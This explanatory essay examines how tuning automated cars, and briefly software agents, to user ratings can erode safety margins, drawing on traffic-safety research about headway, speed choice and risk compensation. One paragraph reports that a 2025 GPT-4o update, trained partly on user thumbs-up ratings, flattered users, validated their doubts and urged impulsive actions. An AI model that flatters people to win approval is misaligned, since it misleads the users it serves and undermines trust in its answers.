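# Can Optimizing for User Preference Quietly Erode Safety Margins in Autonomous Systems?

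## What are safety margins, and how could user preference shrink them?

A vehicle's safety margin is the reserve between its normal driving and an accident, such as a stretch of empty road ahead or a second or two in which to brake. In an automated car, software sets this margin, and companies increasingly adjust the software to what riders like. Riders notice a slow or jerky ride on every trip, but almost none of them will ever see a crash, so a company could, in theory, keep making its cars more popular while also making them more dangerous. The same worry applies to software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, files or accounts. An agent's margin might be a backup copy or a request for confirmation before it deletes a folder, and users can find such requests tiresome.

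In a hypothetical case, an automated car stays 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Riders find it timid because other drivers keep moving into the gap, and the car brakes each time to restore it. The company tries a version that follows at 1.5 seconds. After riders rate it higher, the company updates the whole fleet, which then goes months without a crash.

Those months prove very little. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) notes that crashes are so infrequent and random that crash records are slow to reveal a badly designed road or intersection. The same is true of a badly tuned car. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would average one serious rear-end crash a year at 2 seconds and two a year at 1.5 seconds. If crashes arrive at random, the chance of a crash-free quarter was 78 percent before the update and is 61 percent after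 it. The company will therefore most likely see no serious rear-end crashes in any given quarter, even though the risk has doubled.

### Measuring the margin

Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, place the end of the safety margin at the point of no return, where nothing the driver does can still prevent a crash. The margin is then the distance, in space and time, between the vehicle and that point. It depends on speed, braking capacity and road friction as well as the gap, so a 2-second gap leaves a much smaller margin on ice than on dry asphalt.

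Drivers don't feel the point of no return directly, but they feel discomfort before they reach it. Bärgman and colleagues describe a comfort zone, an envelope around the vehicle within which a driver feels at ease, and "extra motives", such as hurry or anger, that lead drivers to leave it voluntarily. A rider's rating presumably reflects this kind of comfort. But comfort doesn't necessarily change when the point of no return does, and a passenger looking at a phone in the back seat is probably less aware of either than a person at the wheel.

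Time headway, one of two measurements used often in this field, is the number of seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next one reaching it. It equals the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a car has a headway of 2 seconds if it is 60 meters behind another car and 1.5 seconds if it is 45 meters behind.

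Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or course. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference between their speeds. While both cars travel at 30 meters per second, they are not on a collision course and have no time to collision, however close they are. If the car ahead slows to 20 meters per second, the gap closes at 10 meters per second, which leaves 6 seconds from 60 meters and 4.5 seconds from 45. Researchers often invert both measures so that a larger number means more danger. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) does this and sets the inverted time to collision to zero when the vehicles are not on a collision course.

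The retuning in the invented case shows up in headway immediately, on every kilometer of highway, but in time to collision only when something happens ahead.

Green warns in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate* that headway figures can follow different definitions. Highway engineers usually measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, which includes the length of the vehicle ahead. Human factors researchers measure from the rear of the vehicle ahead, as the definition above does, because that gap is the time a driver has to respond. In Green's example, a car travels at 96 km/h with a 1.0-second gap, or 26.8 meters. If the vehicle ahead is a 4.7-meter car, the engineers' figure is about 1.17 seconds. If it is an 18.3-meter tractor-trailer, the two figures differ by nearly 0.7 seconds, which is more than the whole change from 2 to 1.5 seconds. Anyone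 comparing a car's headway across years or studies first needs to check which definition each figure uses.

The half second between a 2-second and a 1.5-second headway matters a lot for a human driver. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, from the road safety charity Brake, reports that drivers take 1.5 seconds on average to perceive, recognize and react to an emergency, a figure Brake obtained from the Transport Research Laboratory. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, a 1.5-second headway is gone by the time both have stopped, while a 2-second headway leaves 15 meters at highway speed.

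A computer can react faster than that, which is a reasonable defense of the retuned car. The defense is weaker for cars that still rely on a human as backup, because in a takeover (a human driver's intervention that ends or overrides automated driving) the person has to react within whatever gap the software has left.

### Three channels

Preference optimization means training or adjusting a system so that people are more likely to choose its behavior, rate it highly or keep it. User preference can affect a car's behavior in at least three ways: through training, settings and product decisions.

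Training is the most technical of them. Developers collect preference pairs, each of which shows two behaviors in the same situation with one marked as preferred. For a car, these might be two recordings of the same highway merge. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores behavior the way the human judges would, and then use its scores to guide further training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for language models, which is to train a model to follow requests, gather human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the first model against the reward model's scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives a simple formula for the pairwise step, in which the difference between two outputs' scores determines how likely people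 are to prefer one to the other. The reward model learns about accidents only if the judges had accidents in mind or the pairs contained some.

Settings let each user choose a margin. Many cars offer driving profiles, such as cautious or assertive, and ordinary cruise control often has a simpler version. Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control* describes a display of one to five lines, where one line means a gap of about 1 second to the vehicle ahead and five lines mean about 3 seconds. A driver who picks one line changes the margin only in their own car. But if the manufacturer makes the most popular setting the default, drivers who never open the menu get that margin too.

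Product decisions don't require machine learning. Managers read ratings, complaints and figures on who stops using the service, and someone changes a number, as in the invented retuning. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a loosely similar real case. Its senior director of product management told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

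The channels can also reinforce one another. In an example from outside driving, user preference influenced both the training of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the decision to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It also made several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it within days.

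### Who decided, and who bears the risk

The difference in disclosure between Volvo's setting and OpenAI's update matters more than the difference in technology. The page that explains the one-line setting also includes a warning that a short interval leaves the driver little time to react and take action, so a driver who chooses it has had the chance to read about the risk. A labelled fast mode in an automated car is also an open trade-off, which people can object to without first having to uncover it.

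Quiet erosion is a loss of margin that no one decided on. It usually happens through drift, a gradual change across versions or months of use in which each step looks acceptable. Once the retuned car's 1.5 seconds becomes the norm, next year's team compares 1.3 seconds with 1.5 instead of the original 2.

The classic account of such a process comes from industrial safety. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that people at work constantly make small adjustments that tend to reduce effort and cost, and that the whole organization therefore migrates toward the boundary of acceptable performance. One of the cases is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Shipyard equipment had added load, passenger managers had let too many people aboard, and operations managers had put crews under time pressure. Each decision-maker was sensibly looking after one part of the business,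 and none could see how their decisions combined.

Rasmussen also explains why nobody notices in time. A well-designed system has several defenses, so a breach in one has no immediate visible effect. In the car's case, the half second of headway is one defense, and good brakes, quick sensors and an attentive driver behind are others. While the others hold, losing the half second looks like an improvement with no downside. But Rasmussen was writing about cost pressure in organizations, and whether user ratings exert similarly strong pressure still needs to be shown.

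A rough test for telling quiet erosion from an open trade is whether anyone with authority over the change compared the risk before and after, and accepted the difference. The same trade can be open to people inside a company and quiet to everyone outside it, as when the company knowingly shortens its cars' following distances but never tells riders.

Even a rider who knows about the trade-off can accept it only for the people in the car. Nearby cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers also bear some of the risk, but only users give ratings.

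Following the vehicle ahead more closely can also increase the risk to the driver behind, because the automated car must brake harder in an emergency. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the automated car starts braking half a second later. To avoid a crash, it must brake at about 4.4 m/s² if it was following from 60 meters, or 5.2 m/s² from 45 meters. (This minimum rate is a standard safety measure, and *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* uses it alongside headway and time to collision.) The automated car can easily manage either stop, but the person following it has to respond to the harder braking with human reactions. A rider who rates the smoother trip five stars has no reason to consider that added risk.

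Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) treat the matter as one of fairness in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert report for the European Commission. According to Robohub's summary, *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, safety improvements should come with a fair distribution of risk and protect the basic rights of vulnerable road users. User ratings alone can't ensure this, however many a company collects. It would have to come from outside the ratings, for instance through a hard constraint such as a minimum headway that no rating can lower.

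### What would count as evidence

Showing that user preference has eroded a safety margin requires establishing that the system's behavior changed, that user preference caused the change, and that the change raised accident risk. Many stories about aggressive driving by automated cars establish only one of these, so readers have to assume the other two.

Behavior is the easiest to check. Checking it requires measuring the same quantity, defined the same way, across versions and in comparable conditions. The conditions matter because a fleet's headways can shrink when the company expands from quiet suburbs into a crowded downtown, even if the software hasn't changed.

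It is harder to show that user preference caused a margin to shrink, because companies have many reasons to make a car bolder. Better sensors may justify a shorter gap. Shorter trips let each taxi serve more customers, which benefits the company financially whether or not riders care. Waymo's product director told Bindley that the company needed assertive cars to scale up in a city as busy as San Francisco, which is not quite the same as saying that riders wanted them. The cleanest evidence would be a comparison of two versions of one system that differ only in whether developers trained or tuned them on user preference. Without that, records of why a company made a change would help a good deal.

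Crashes are too rare to count over a few months, so researchers estimate their risk from more frequent events, such as near misses, which are called surrogate safety measures. To tell whether a safety margin has shrunk, they have to compare the system with its own earlier version. An automated car can lose half its margin and still crash less often than human drivers do, so a company that cites only the comparison with humans hasn't shown that the margin stayed the same. Accidents may also increase without any change to the software if drivers pay less attention because the car seems to protect them. Traffic researchers call this risk compensation, taking more risk because one feels better protected, and it needs to be distinguished from a change in the car.

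A smaller margin doesn't always mean more risk. Waymo's product director also said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. A car that hesitates halfway into an intersection, or brakes for every vehicle that cuts in, could cause trouble for the traffic around it. Rasmussen argued that in industry, operating close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because people under pressure will wear down the excessive margin in unpredictable ways. In the invented case, the car with the 2-second gap braked every time someone slipped in, and each stop carried some risk of a collision from behind. The update removed some of those stops but left less room for an emergency that happens once in a few million kilometers. The riders' ratings don't contain the data needed to tell which effect is larger.

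## How much safety do drivers give up for speed?

Drivers of ordinary cars set part of their own safety margin when they choose a speed. Like riders in an automated car, they can save time on every trip and almost never crash. A company that copies drivers' preferences also copies any mistakes they make in trading safety for speed, so those preferences are a decent guide to what its riders would want on reflection only if drivers judge the trade-off well.

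### Choosing a speed

Tarko, a researcher at Purdue University, modeled the choice as a sum that drivers try to keep small. Economists call such a sum a disutility, meaning everything about the trip that the traveler would rather avoid:

trip disutility = cost of travel time + perceived crash risk + expected fines

Driving faster reduces the first term, for travel time, and increases the other two, for danger and tickets. The driver prefers the speed at which the total is smallest, because beyond it the time saved is worth less than the added danger and chance of a ticket.

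Tarko fitted the model to the speeds of cars and trucks on four-lane rural and suburban roads in Indiana. The sites differed in layout and surroundings but served much the same population of drivers, so differences in speed between sites were mostly due to the road. From these speeds, Tarko estimated how drivers valued their time, how dangerous they thought each road was and how much they worried about the police. Intersections, roadside development and sidewalks notably affected how dangerous a road seemed to drivers. Speed limits seemed to make slow drivers speed up as well as making fast drivers slow down.

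The model assumes bounded rationality, which means that people choose sensibly given what they know and can work out, even if they misjudge the danger. A driver who believes a road is half as dangerous as it is will choose a speed as methodically as a well-informed driver, but will drive faster. Observed speeds therefore show the trade-off drivers think they are making between safety and speed, which may differ from the actual one.

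*Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to an American report on managing speed, argues that even drivers who say they never think about the trade-off between safety and speed still make it. Hardly anyone drives as fast as the car will go, even on roads with little enforcement, and in bad weather people often slow to well below the limit. Drivers probably rely on rules of thumb from earlier trips instead of weighing the trade-off each time.

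Those rules seem to reflect real differences between roads. *Subjective and objective risks consideration in modeling highway safety*, a Purdue dissertation that Tarko supervised, concludes that drivers can, on average, perceive a road's crash risk from its characteristics and adjust their speed. But to weigh safety against speed, drivers also need to know how much time a higher speed saves on a given road and how much danger it adds, and people are bad at estimating both.

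### How much time does speed save?

The time saved by speeding up from V1 to V2 over a distance D is

time saved = D × (1/V1 − 1/V2)

The faster a car is already going, the less time each extra kilometer per hour saves. On a 100-kilometer trip, going from 30 to 40 km/h saves 50 minutes, while going from 70 to 110 km/h saves only 31.

People tend to get this backward. *Exploring the time-saving bias* (Peer, 2010) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ola Svenson asked people to compare two road improvements with these speeds. They preferred the one that raised speeds from 70 to 110. This is an example of the time-saving bias, in which people overestimate the time they save by speeding up from a high speed and underestimate it when they start from a low one.

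Svenson also found a formula that describes the typical wrong answer:

judged time saved = c × D × (V2 − V1)/V2

Here c is a constant. In Peer's example, speeding up from 40 to 60 km/h on a 20-kilometer trip saves 10 minutes, but the formula predicts a guess of about 7, which implies that c is roughly one minute per kilometer. With the same constant, the predicted guesses for the 100-kilometer trip are 25 minutes for the slow road and 36 for the fast one, even though speeding up on the slow road saves more time. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that the ratio of judged to real savings grows in proportion to the starting speed, so the predicted guess is about right for a driver starting at 60 km/h and twice the true saving for one starting at 120.

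The formula is only a rough description. When Peer asked 79 drivers about a truck that speeds up from 40 km/h, they underestimated the time saved by 8 percent on average, while the formula with that constant implies they would underestimate it by a third.

Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested whether people make the same mistake while driving. Twelve people in a Swedish driving simulator drove 8.5 kilometers at 30 km/h, then repeated the stretch and tried to save exactly three minutes. They did the same over 28.3 kilometers at 100 km/h. They had a speedometer but weren't told the time or the distance. From 30 km/h, they saved 6.14 minutes on average but believed they had saved 3.56. From 100 km/h, they saved 2.21 minutes but believed they had saved 3.25. The sample is small, but both errors went in the predicted direction. The drivers also estimated their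 average speeds accurately, so misjudged speed doesn't explain the result.

On the fast road, these drivers averaged about 114 km/h when they needed 121, because they overestimated how much time each extra kilometer per hour would save. The same bias encourages a driver with no deadline to go faster, because the time saved seems to justify more risk than it does. Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, modeled such drivers on German highways and concluded that the bias makes them drive faster than is best for themselves.

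At low speeds, drivers in a hurry go too fast. The simulator drivers averaged 45.5 km/h on the slow road, when 36.4 km/h would have been enough to gain the three minutes they were trying to save. The time-saving bias also seems to matter for the speeds people say they would choose. In *The time-saving bias, speed choices and driving behavior* (Peer, 2011), it predicted those choices better than anything except how often drivers committed ordinary traffic violations.

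### How much danger does speed add?

The best-known answer comes from Nilsson, who proposed in 1981 that crashes rise with a power of the average speed of traffic:

fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new mean speed / old mean speed)⁴

The exponent is 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone and 2 for all injury crashes. According to *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010), these relationships came from many changes to rural speed limits in Sweden between 1967 and 1972.

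Suppose traffic that has been averaging 100 km/h speeds up by 5 percent. Fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, and 1.05 to the fourth power is about 1.22, so they increase by about 22 percent. In return, each driver saves 34 seconds on a 20-kilometer trip.

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, checked whether the relationship still holds in modern traffic. They pooled studies published after 2000 in which a new speed limit or a change in enforcement had altered the mean speed. The curves came out steeper than Nilsson's, with an exponent of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. An exponential form fitted the data about equally well:

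crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × (new speed − old speed))

With speeds in km/h, β is 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. In the power model, slowing from 90 to 60 km/h prevents the same share of deaths as slowing from 30 to 20, because both cut speed by a third. In the exponential model, the effect depends only on the difference in km/h, so the 30 km/h reduction prevents a much larger share of deaths than the 10 km/h reduction.

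For an increase from 100 to 105 km/h, the models give quite different answers:

| Model | Fatal outcomes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's power model | 22% more fatal crashes | 10% more |
| Updated power model | 31% more deaths | 21% more |
| Updated exponential model | 49% more deaths | 35% more |

The exponential figures are the least certain here. The two updated models roughly agree at around 70 km/h but diverge at higher speeds, and the data were least reliable for the fastest roads. Estimates from those roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues considered this implausible, so they repeated the analysis using only initial speeds of 95 km/h or less. They also had just 18 estimates for deaths.

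The effect of speed also depends on the type of road. *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* reports that serious casualties rise most steeply with speed on freeways, less steeply on rural highways, and least steeply on urban arterial roads. On American interstates, deaths may rise even more steeply than the fourth power of speed in Nilsson's model. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) studied states that raised the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph. They estimated that speeds rose by about 4 percent and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent, whereas a fourth-power relationship would have predicted a 17 percent rise in fatality rates.

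These figures describe whole streams of traffic, and speed could affect an individual driver's risk differently. To check, Elvik and colleagues reanalyzed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with those of other cars. The relationship had the same shape, though perhaps slightly weaker. But the original studies hadn't controlled for the kind of person who drives fast, so part of the apparent effect of speed may come from other things those drivers do.

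Modern safety equipment hasn't flattened the curve, at least in these data. Elvik and colleagues suggest a possible reason. An older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, whereas a driver with stability control and emergency brake assistance may just manage to avoid the crash at 50. The last 5 km/h then makes a difference that it didn't make before. (This explanation leaves aside risk compensation.)

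### What drivers believe about the danger

Drivers know that speed is dangerous, but they underestimate how quickly the danger grows. *Driving speed changes and subjective estimates of time savings* (Svenson, 2009) found that people underestimated the increase in injury accidents at higher speeds and underestimated the increase in fatal ones by much more.

Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2018), in *Different heuristics and same bias*, measured the error with an online questionnaire that 123 Americans completed. In one question, respondents estimated how many people would die each year at an average speed of 40 mph on a road with 100 deaths a year at 30 mph. The average answer was 127, while the fourth-power rule gives 316. For a rise from 30 to 60 mph, people expected 203 deaths, while the rule gives 1,600.

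The second comparison is a little unfair, since average speed has doubled on few roads and power laws are unreliable for changes that large. The fourth power may also be too steep for city streets. But the average answers to both questions were close to what people would give if they thought deaths rise in proportion to speed, and the power models' estimated exponents for mean traffic speed are all well above one.

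The same shortcut appears in judgments of stopping distance. Svenson and colleagues told participants that an alert driver can stop from 20 mph in 40 feet, then asked about 60 mph. The average guess was about 120 feet, triple the distance for triple the speed. The correct figure is 239 feet.

In another experiment, reported in *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments*, Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues (2012) described a car that brakes from about 30 km/h and stops just short of a line or a child. They asked how fast the car would be going when it reached the same spot if it had been traveling at 50 km/h instead. People at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly students, answered 25 km/h on average.

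The faster car is still traveling at 50 km/h when it reaches the point where the slower car stops, though most people would guess that it had lost about half its speed by then. With a one-second reaction time on a dry road, the slower car needs about 12.8 meters to stop. The faster car covers 13.9 meters before its driver begins to brake, leaving the driver no safety margin.

### The price of 26 seconds

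Drivers gain very little time by speeding. *Speeding in urban environments* (Ellison and Greaves, 2015) analyzed five weeks of everyday driving by 106 people in Sydney and found that the average driver saved 26 seconds a day.

American figures are similar. Jayaprakash and Northrop analyzed more than 120 million trips from four days in 2021. They calculated that keeping every vehicle within the limit would have added about 54 seconds per person per day, according to Nature Asia's *Avoiding speeding could have saved US drivers $22 million daily in 2021* (2026). The average daily distance was 28.6 miles (46 kilometers), according to Fortune (2026). The analysis covered only roads with limits of 45 mph or more and ignored how traffic would change if everyone slowed down, so the true figure could differ somewhat.

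For roads with a 100 km/h limit, the Sydney study, *Speeding in urban environments*, also estimates one death for every 18,947 hours that the population saves by speeding, and one injury for every 1,407 hours. If each person killed had 40 years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, speeding on those roads would take away roughly 18 hours of life for each hour it saved, not counting injuries.

This estimate of the safety drivers give up for speed divides the casualties associated with speeding by the hours saved. The hours are scaled up from 106 drivers to everyone who uses such roads, which assumes that the 106 drove like the rest of the population. However, people who know that researchers are recording them may drive more carefully than usual. Some speeding drivers who crash are also drunk or tired, and would have crashed at the limit too. If the ratio includes deaths from those crashes,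 it overstates how much safety drivers give up by speeding.

An average also combines mild and extreme speeding, though extreme speeding adds more risk for each second saved. By Nilsson's fourth-power rule, going from 100 to 105 km/h over 20 kilometers adds about 0.6 percent to the risk of a fatal crash for each second saved. Going from 100 to 140 adds about 1.4 percent per second. Someone who drives slightly over the limit therefore probably takes on less risk per hour saved than the Sydney average, and the fastest drivers take on more.

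Ashenfelter and Greenstone found far fewer deaths per hour saved under the higher interstate limit, about one for every 125,000 hours. Because they measured the extra deaths after the law changed, they didn't have to decide which crashes speeding caused. Their estimate also covers different roads, and a general rise in speed instead of individual drivers breaking the limit. But even at that rate, if each person killed would have lived another 40 years, nearly three hours of life are lost for every hour saved.

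### Would better-informed drivers slow down?

Drivers' choices seem to be a poor guide to what they would choose if they understood the trade between time and safety. At highway speeds, drivers overestimate the time they save by going faster and underestimate the added danger, and for a driver without a deadline, both errors favor driving faster. If a company inferred from drivers' speeds how much risk they accept per minute saved, it would overestimate their appetite for risk.

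Time and comfort are real goods, though, and people may rationally accept some risk for them. A 30 km/h limit on every highway would save many lives, but almost nobody wants one. The person who spends 26 seconds less in traffic also chose to do so, and adding up seconds and deaths across a city leaves out whatever that person enjoyed about the drive. Drivers also care about danger. In a New Zealand survey for NZTA, the country's transport agency, drivers agreed more strongly that safety and penalties kept them from speeding than that they sped to save time.

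van Benthem (2011), in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, gives this reply some support. When California, Oregon and Washington raised highway limits by 10 mph, traffic sped up by only 3 to 4 mph, but fatal accidents increased by 34 to 60 percent. Many individual drivers nevertheless came out ahead after paying for their own fuel and bearing their own risk. This was true for anyone whose choices imply a value of $6.0 million or less for preventing one expected death, which is within the usual range of estimates. For those drivers, going faster could be a reasonable choice even with perfect information.

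A simplified version of Tarko's model helps explain how drivers can badly misjudge danger yet end up only slightly worse off overall. It leaves out fines and assumes that the crash cost rises with the fourth power of speed. A driver who perceives only half of that cost goes 15 percent faster than a well-informed driver with the same preferences, and has a 74 percent higher risk of a fatal crash. But the combined cost of travel time and crashes is only about 4 percent higher, because the time saved makes up for most of the added risk.

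Tscharaktschiew also estimates a small loss for Germany, where the time-saving bias costs a representative driver at most 1.2 cents per kilometer, or roughly €500 to €1,500 over a lifetime. This individual cost disappeared when the calculation included the use of the tax revenue from the extra fuel. Drivers are unlikely to notice such a small loss, so experience does little to correct the bias.

Higher speed limits are harder to justify when we count the harm to other people. Van Benthem estimates that their social costs were three to ten times their social benefits, because drivers ignore the pollution they cause and the injuries they inflict on others. For society as a whole, the higher limits would be justified only if preventing a death were worth less than $0.9 million. Pollution accounts for a good part of the gap between costs and benefits, so the gap would presumably be smaller for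 electric cars, but they would still injure other people.

Better information could correct drivers' misjudgments about time and danger, but it wouldn't give them a reason to consider the risk to others. *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* describes that risk as the main justification for regulating speed.

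## Do drivers use up the safety that better cars give them?

Speeding uses up some of a driver's safety margin, and a better car gives drivers more margin to use up. If new brakes shorten a car's stopping distance by 5 meters, a driver who keeps the same following distance gains 5 meters of margin, but one who follows 5 meters closer gains none. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that drivers soon learn how quickly the new brakes stop the car and then follow more closely, leaving the same relative margin as before. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes them at the start of a review of the research that followed.

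Much of that research is about how far risk compensation goes. The extent matters for automated cars because it indicates what people want from a safety improvement. If they would rather trade nearly all of it for speed or comfort, a company that tunes its cars to please them has a reason to use each improvement in its sensors to make the cars faster or more comfortable instead of safer.

### Part of the gain, or all of it

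In 1975, the economist Peltzman modeled drivers as accepting a risk of death in exchange for "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Safety equipment makes driving at the same speed less risky. Just as people usually buy more of a product when its price falls, drivers respond to the lower risk by speeding up. This cancels some of the safety gain, though Peltzman's model doesn't predict how much.

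Peltzman's data from American roads between 1947 and 1972 suggested that drivers had used up all of the added safety. The equipment that the United States began to require in the 1960s, such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns, seemed to have no effect on the highway death rate. Some of the harm had apparently shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

The psychologist Wilde proposed that drivers compensate completely for safety improvements, a theory he called risk homeostasis. People have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior to keep the risk they feel at that level, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. A driver who feels less risk in a safer car speeds up or pays less attention until the felt risk returns to the target. According to the theory, a safety measure has a lasting effect only if it makes people want less risk, for example by rewarding drivers who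 haven't crashed.

The usual example is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, because the change felt dangerous and drivers took great care. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their old level. But critics object that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target level of risk or how a researcher could measure it, which makes the theory hard to test on any one driver.

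It is easier to test on whole populations. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, gives a formula that puts both accounts on one scale:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody behaves differently, and f measures how people respond. If f is 0, people get the full expected benefit. They get half of it if f is −0.5 and none if f is −1. Below −1, the safety measure makes people less safe than before. Peltzman's model is compatible with any value from just below 0 down to −1, while Wilde's theory requires a value very close to −1 in the long run.

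Leonard Evans describes a small experiment in which drivers partly compensated for better acceleration. Drivers waiting at a crossroads decided whether they still had time to cross in front of an oncoming car, and the researchers could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full power gave drivers an extra half second of margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three quarters of the extra margin.

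### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer, and they generally shorten stopping distances. In the 1980s, a German analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car could prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested Wilde's theory on taxi drivers in Munich, whom they randomly assigned to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. German insurance data showed higher crash rates for cars with anti-lock brakes, but risk-takers may have been more likely to buy those cars. Random assignment avoided this problem because the drivers didn't choose their brakes.

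Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, held their lane less accurately and braked extremely hard more often. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of the company's records, they had more accidents on slippery roads, where anti-lock brakes should be most useful. The mechanisms Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified included drivers being inattentive because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions.

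f therefore appears to be around −1 for the number of accidents, as Wilde predicted. But the study may have been too small to detect a 10 percent benefit, and the German prediction concerned only severe crashes. Leonard Evans points out that the accidents the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced total harm, though by less than expected. The further year of records doesn't support this, since Vrolix reports no difference in severity for that year.

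Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes kept an average time headway of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 km/h, that is 49 meters instead of 62.

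At 80 km/h, a driver who follows 0.6 seconds closer gives up about 13 meters, which is more than better brakes can recover on a dry road. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road needs about 35 meters to stop from that speed, not counting the driver's reaction time. To stop 13 meters sooner, it would have to brake at about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tires can manage. On a wet road, a car with locked wheels might brake at only 4 m/s², and an improvement to about 5 m/s² would be enough to recover the 13 meters.

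The Oslo drivers weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from who drove which taxi. Sagberg and colleagues found no difference in speed, perhaps because traffic was too dense for anyone to drive as fast as they liked.

Ordinary American drivers didn't seem to drive differently with anti-lock brakes. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent identical cars to 12 commuters in Ohio for two months each. The anti-lock brakes worked for one month, and for the other the researchers removed the fuse and hid every sign of the system. They told the drivers that the study was about data collection equipment. Speed, headway, acceleration and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months.

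Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, although the same method detected differences between younger and older drivers. Drivers' ignorance about their brakes may explain more of the contrast with the taxis. In a national survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 18 percent of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and many who had heard of the system didn't know what it did. On a closed course, people who practiced hard braking with anti-lock brakes then drove faster. Taxi drivers spend all day in the same car, so they have more chances to learn what its brakes can do.

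A safety feature can have a disappointing record for reasons other than compensation. Vrolix describes an American study of two-car crashes on wet roads, in which cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts is probably due to the danger hard braking poses to the driver behind, not to less careful driving.

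### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Later studies of vehicle safety standards found much less compensation than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the analysis to 1981 and accounted for more influences on road deaths, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some sign that the standards had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to offset the lives saved inside cars.

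Seat-belt laws offer a better test, because American states passed them at different times. Graham and the economist William Evans (1991) studied all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, allowing for unemployment, miles driven and lasting differences between states. The laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists.

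The 8 percent fall in occupant deaths is hard to reconcile with risk homeostasis. If belted drivers had taken more risk until they felt as much danger as before, deaths should have returned to their old level. Instead, the fall was in line with engineers' estimates of how well belts work, and Evans and Graham rejected the theory.

The data end only a few years after the first state laws, so a defender of Wilde could argue that drivers had not finished adjusting. But Swedish drivers took about a year to get used to the other side of the road. The defender could also argue that the risk had only moved to people outside the car. But car occupants made up most of those killed on American roads, so an 8 percent fall in their deaths saves more lives than are lost through the increases among the other groups.

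A similar pattern appeared in Britain after seat belts became compulsory in 1983. Harvey and Durbin (1986) estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They were cautious about attributing the increases to drivers compensating for the added safety, since something else could have changed at the same time.

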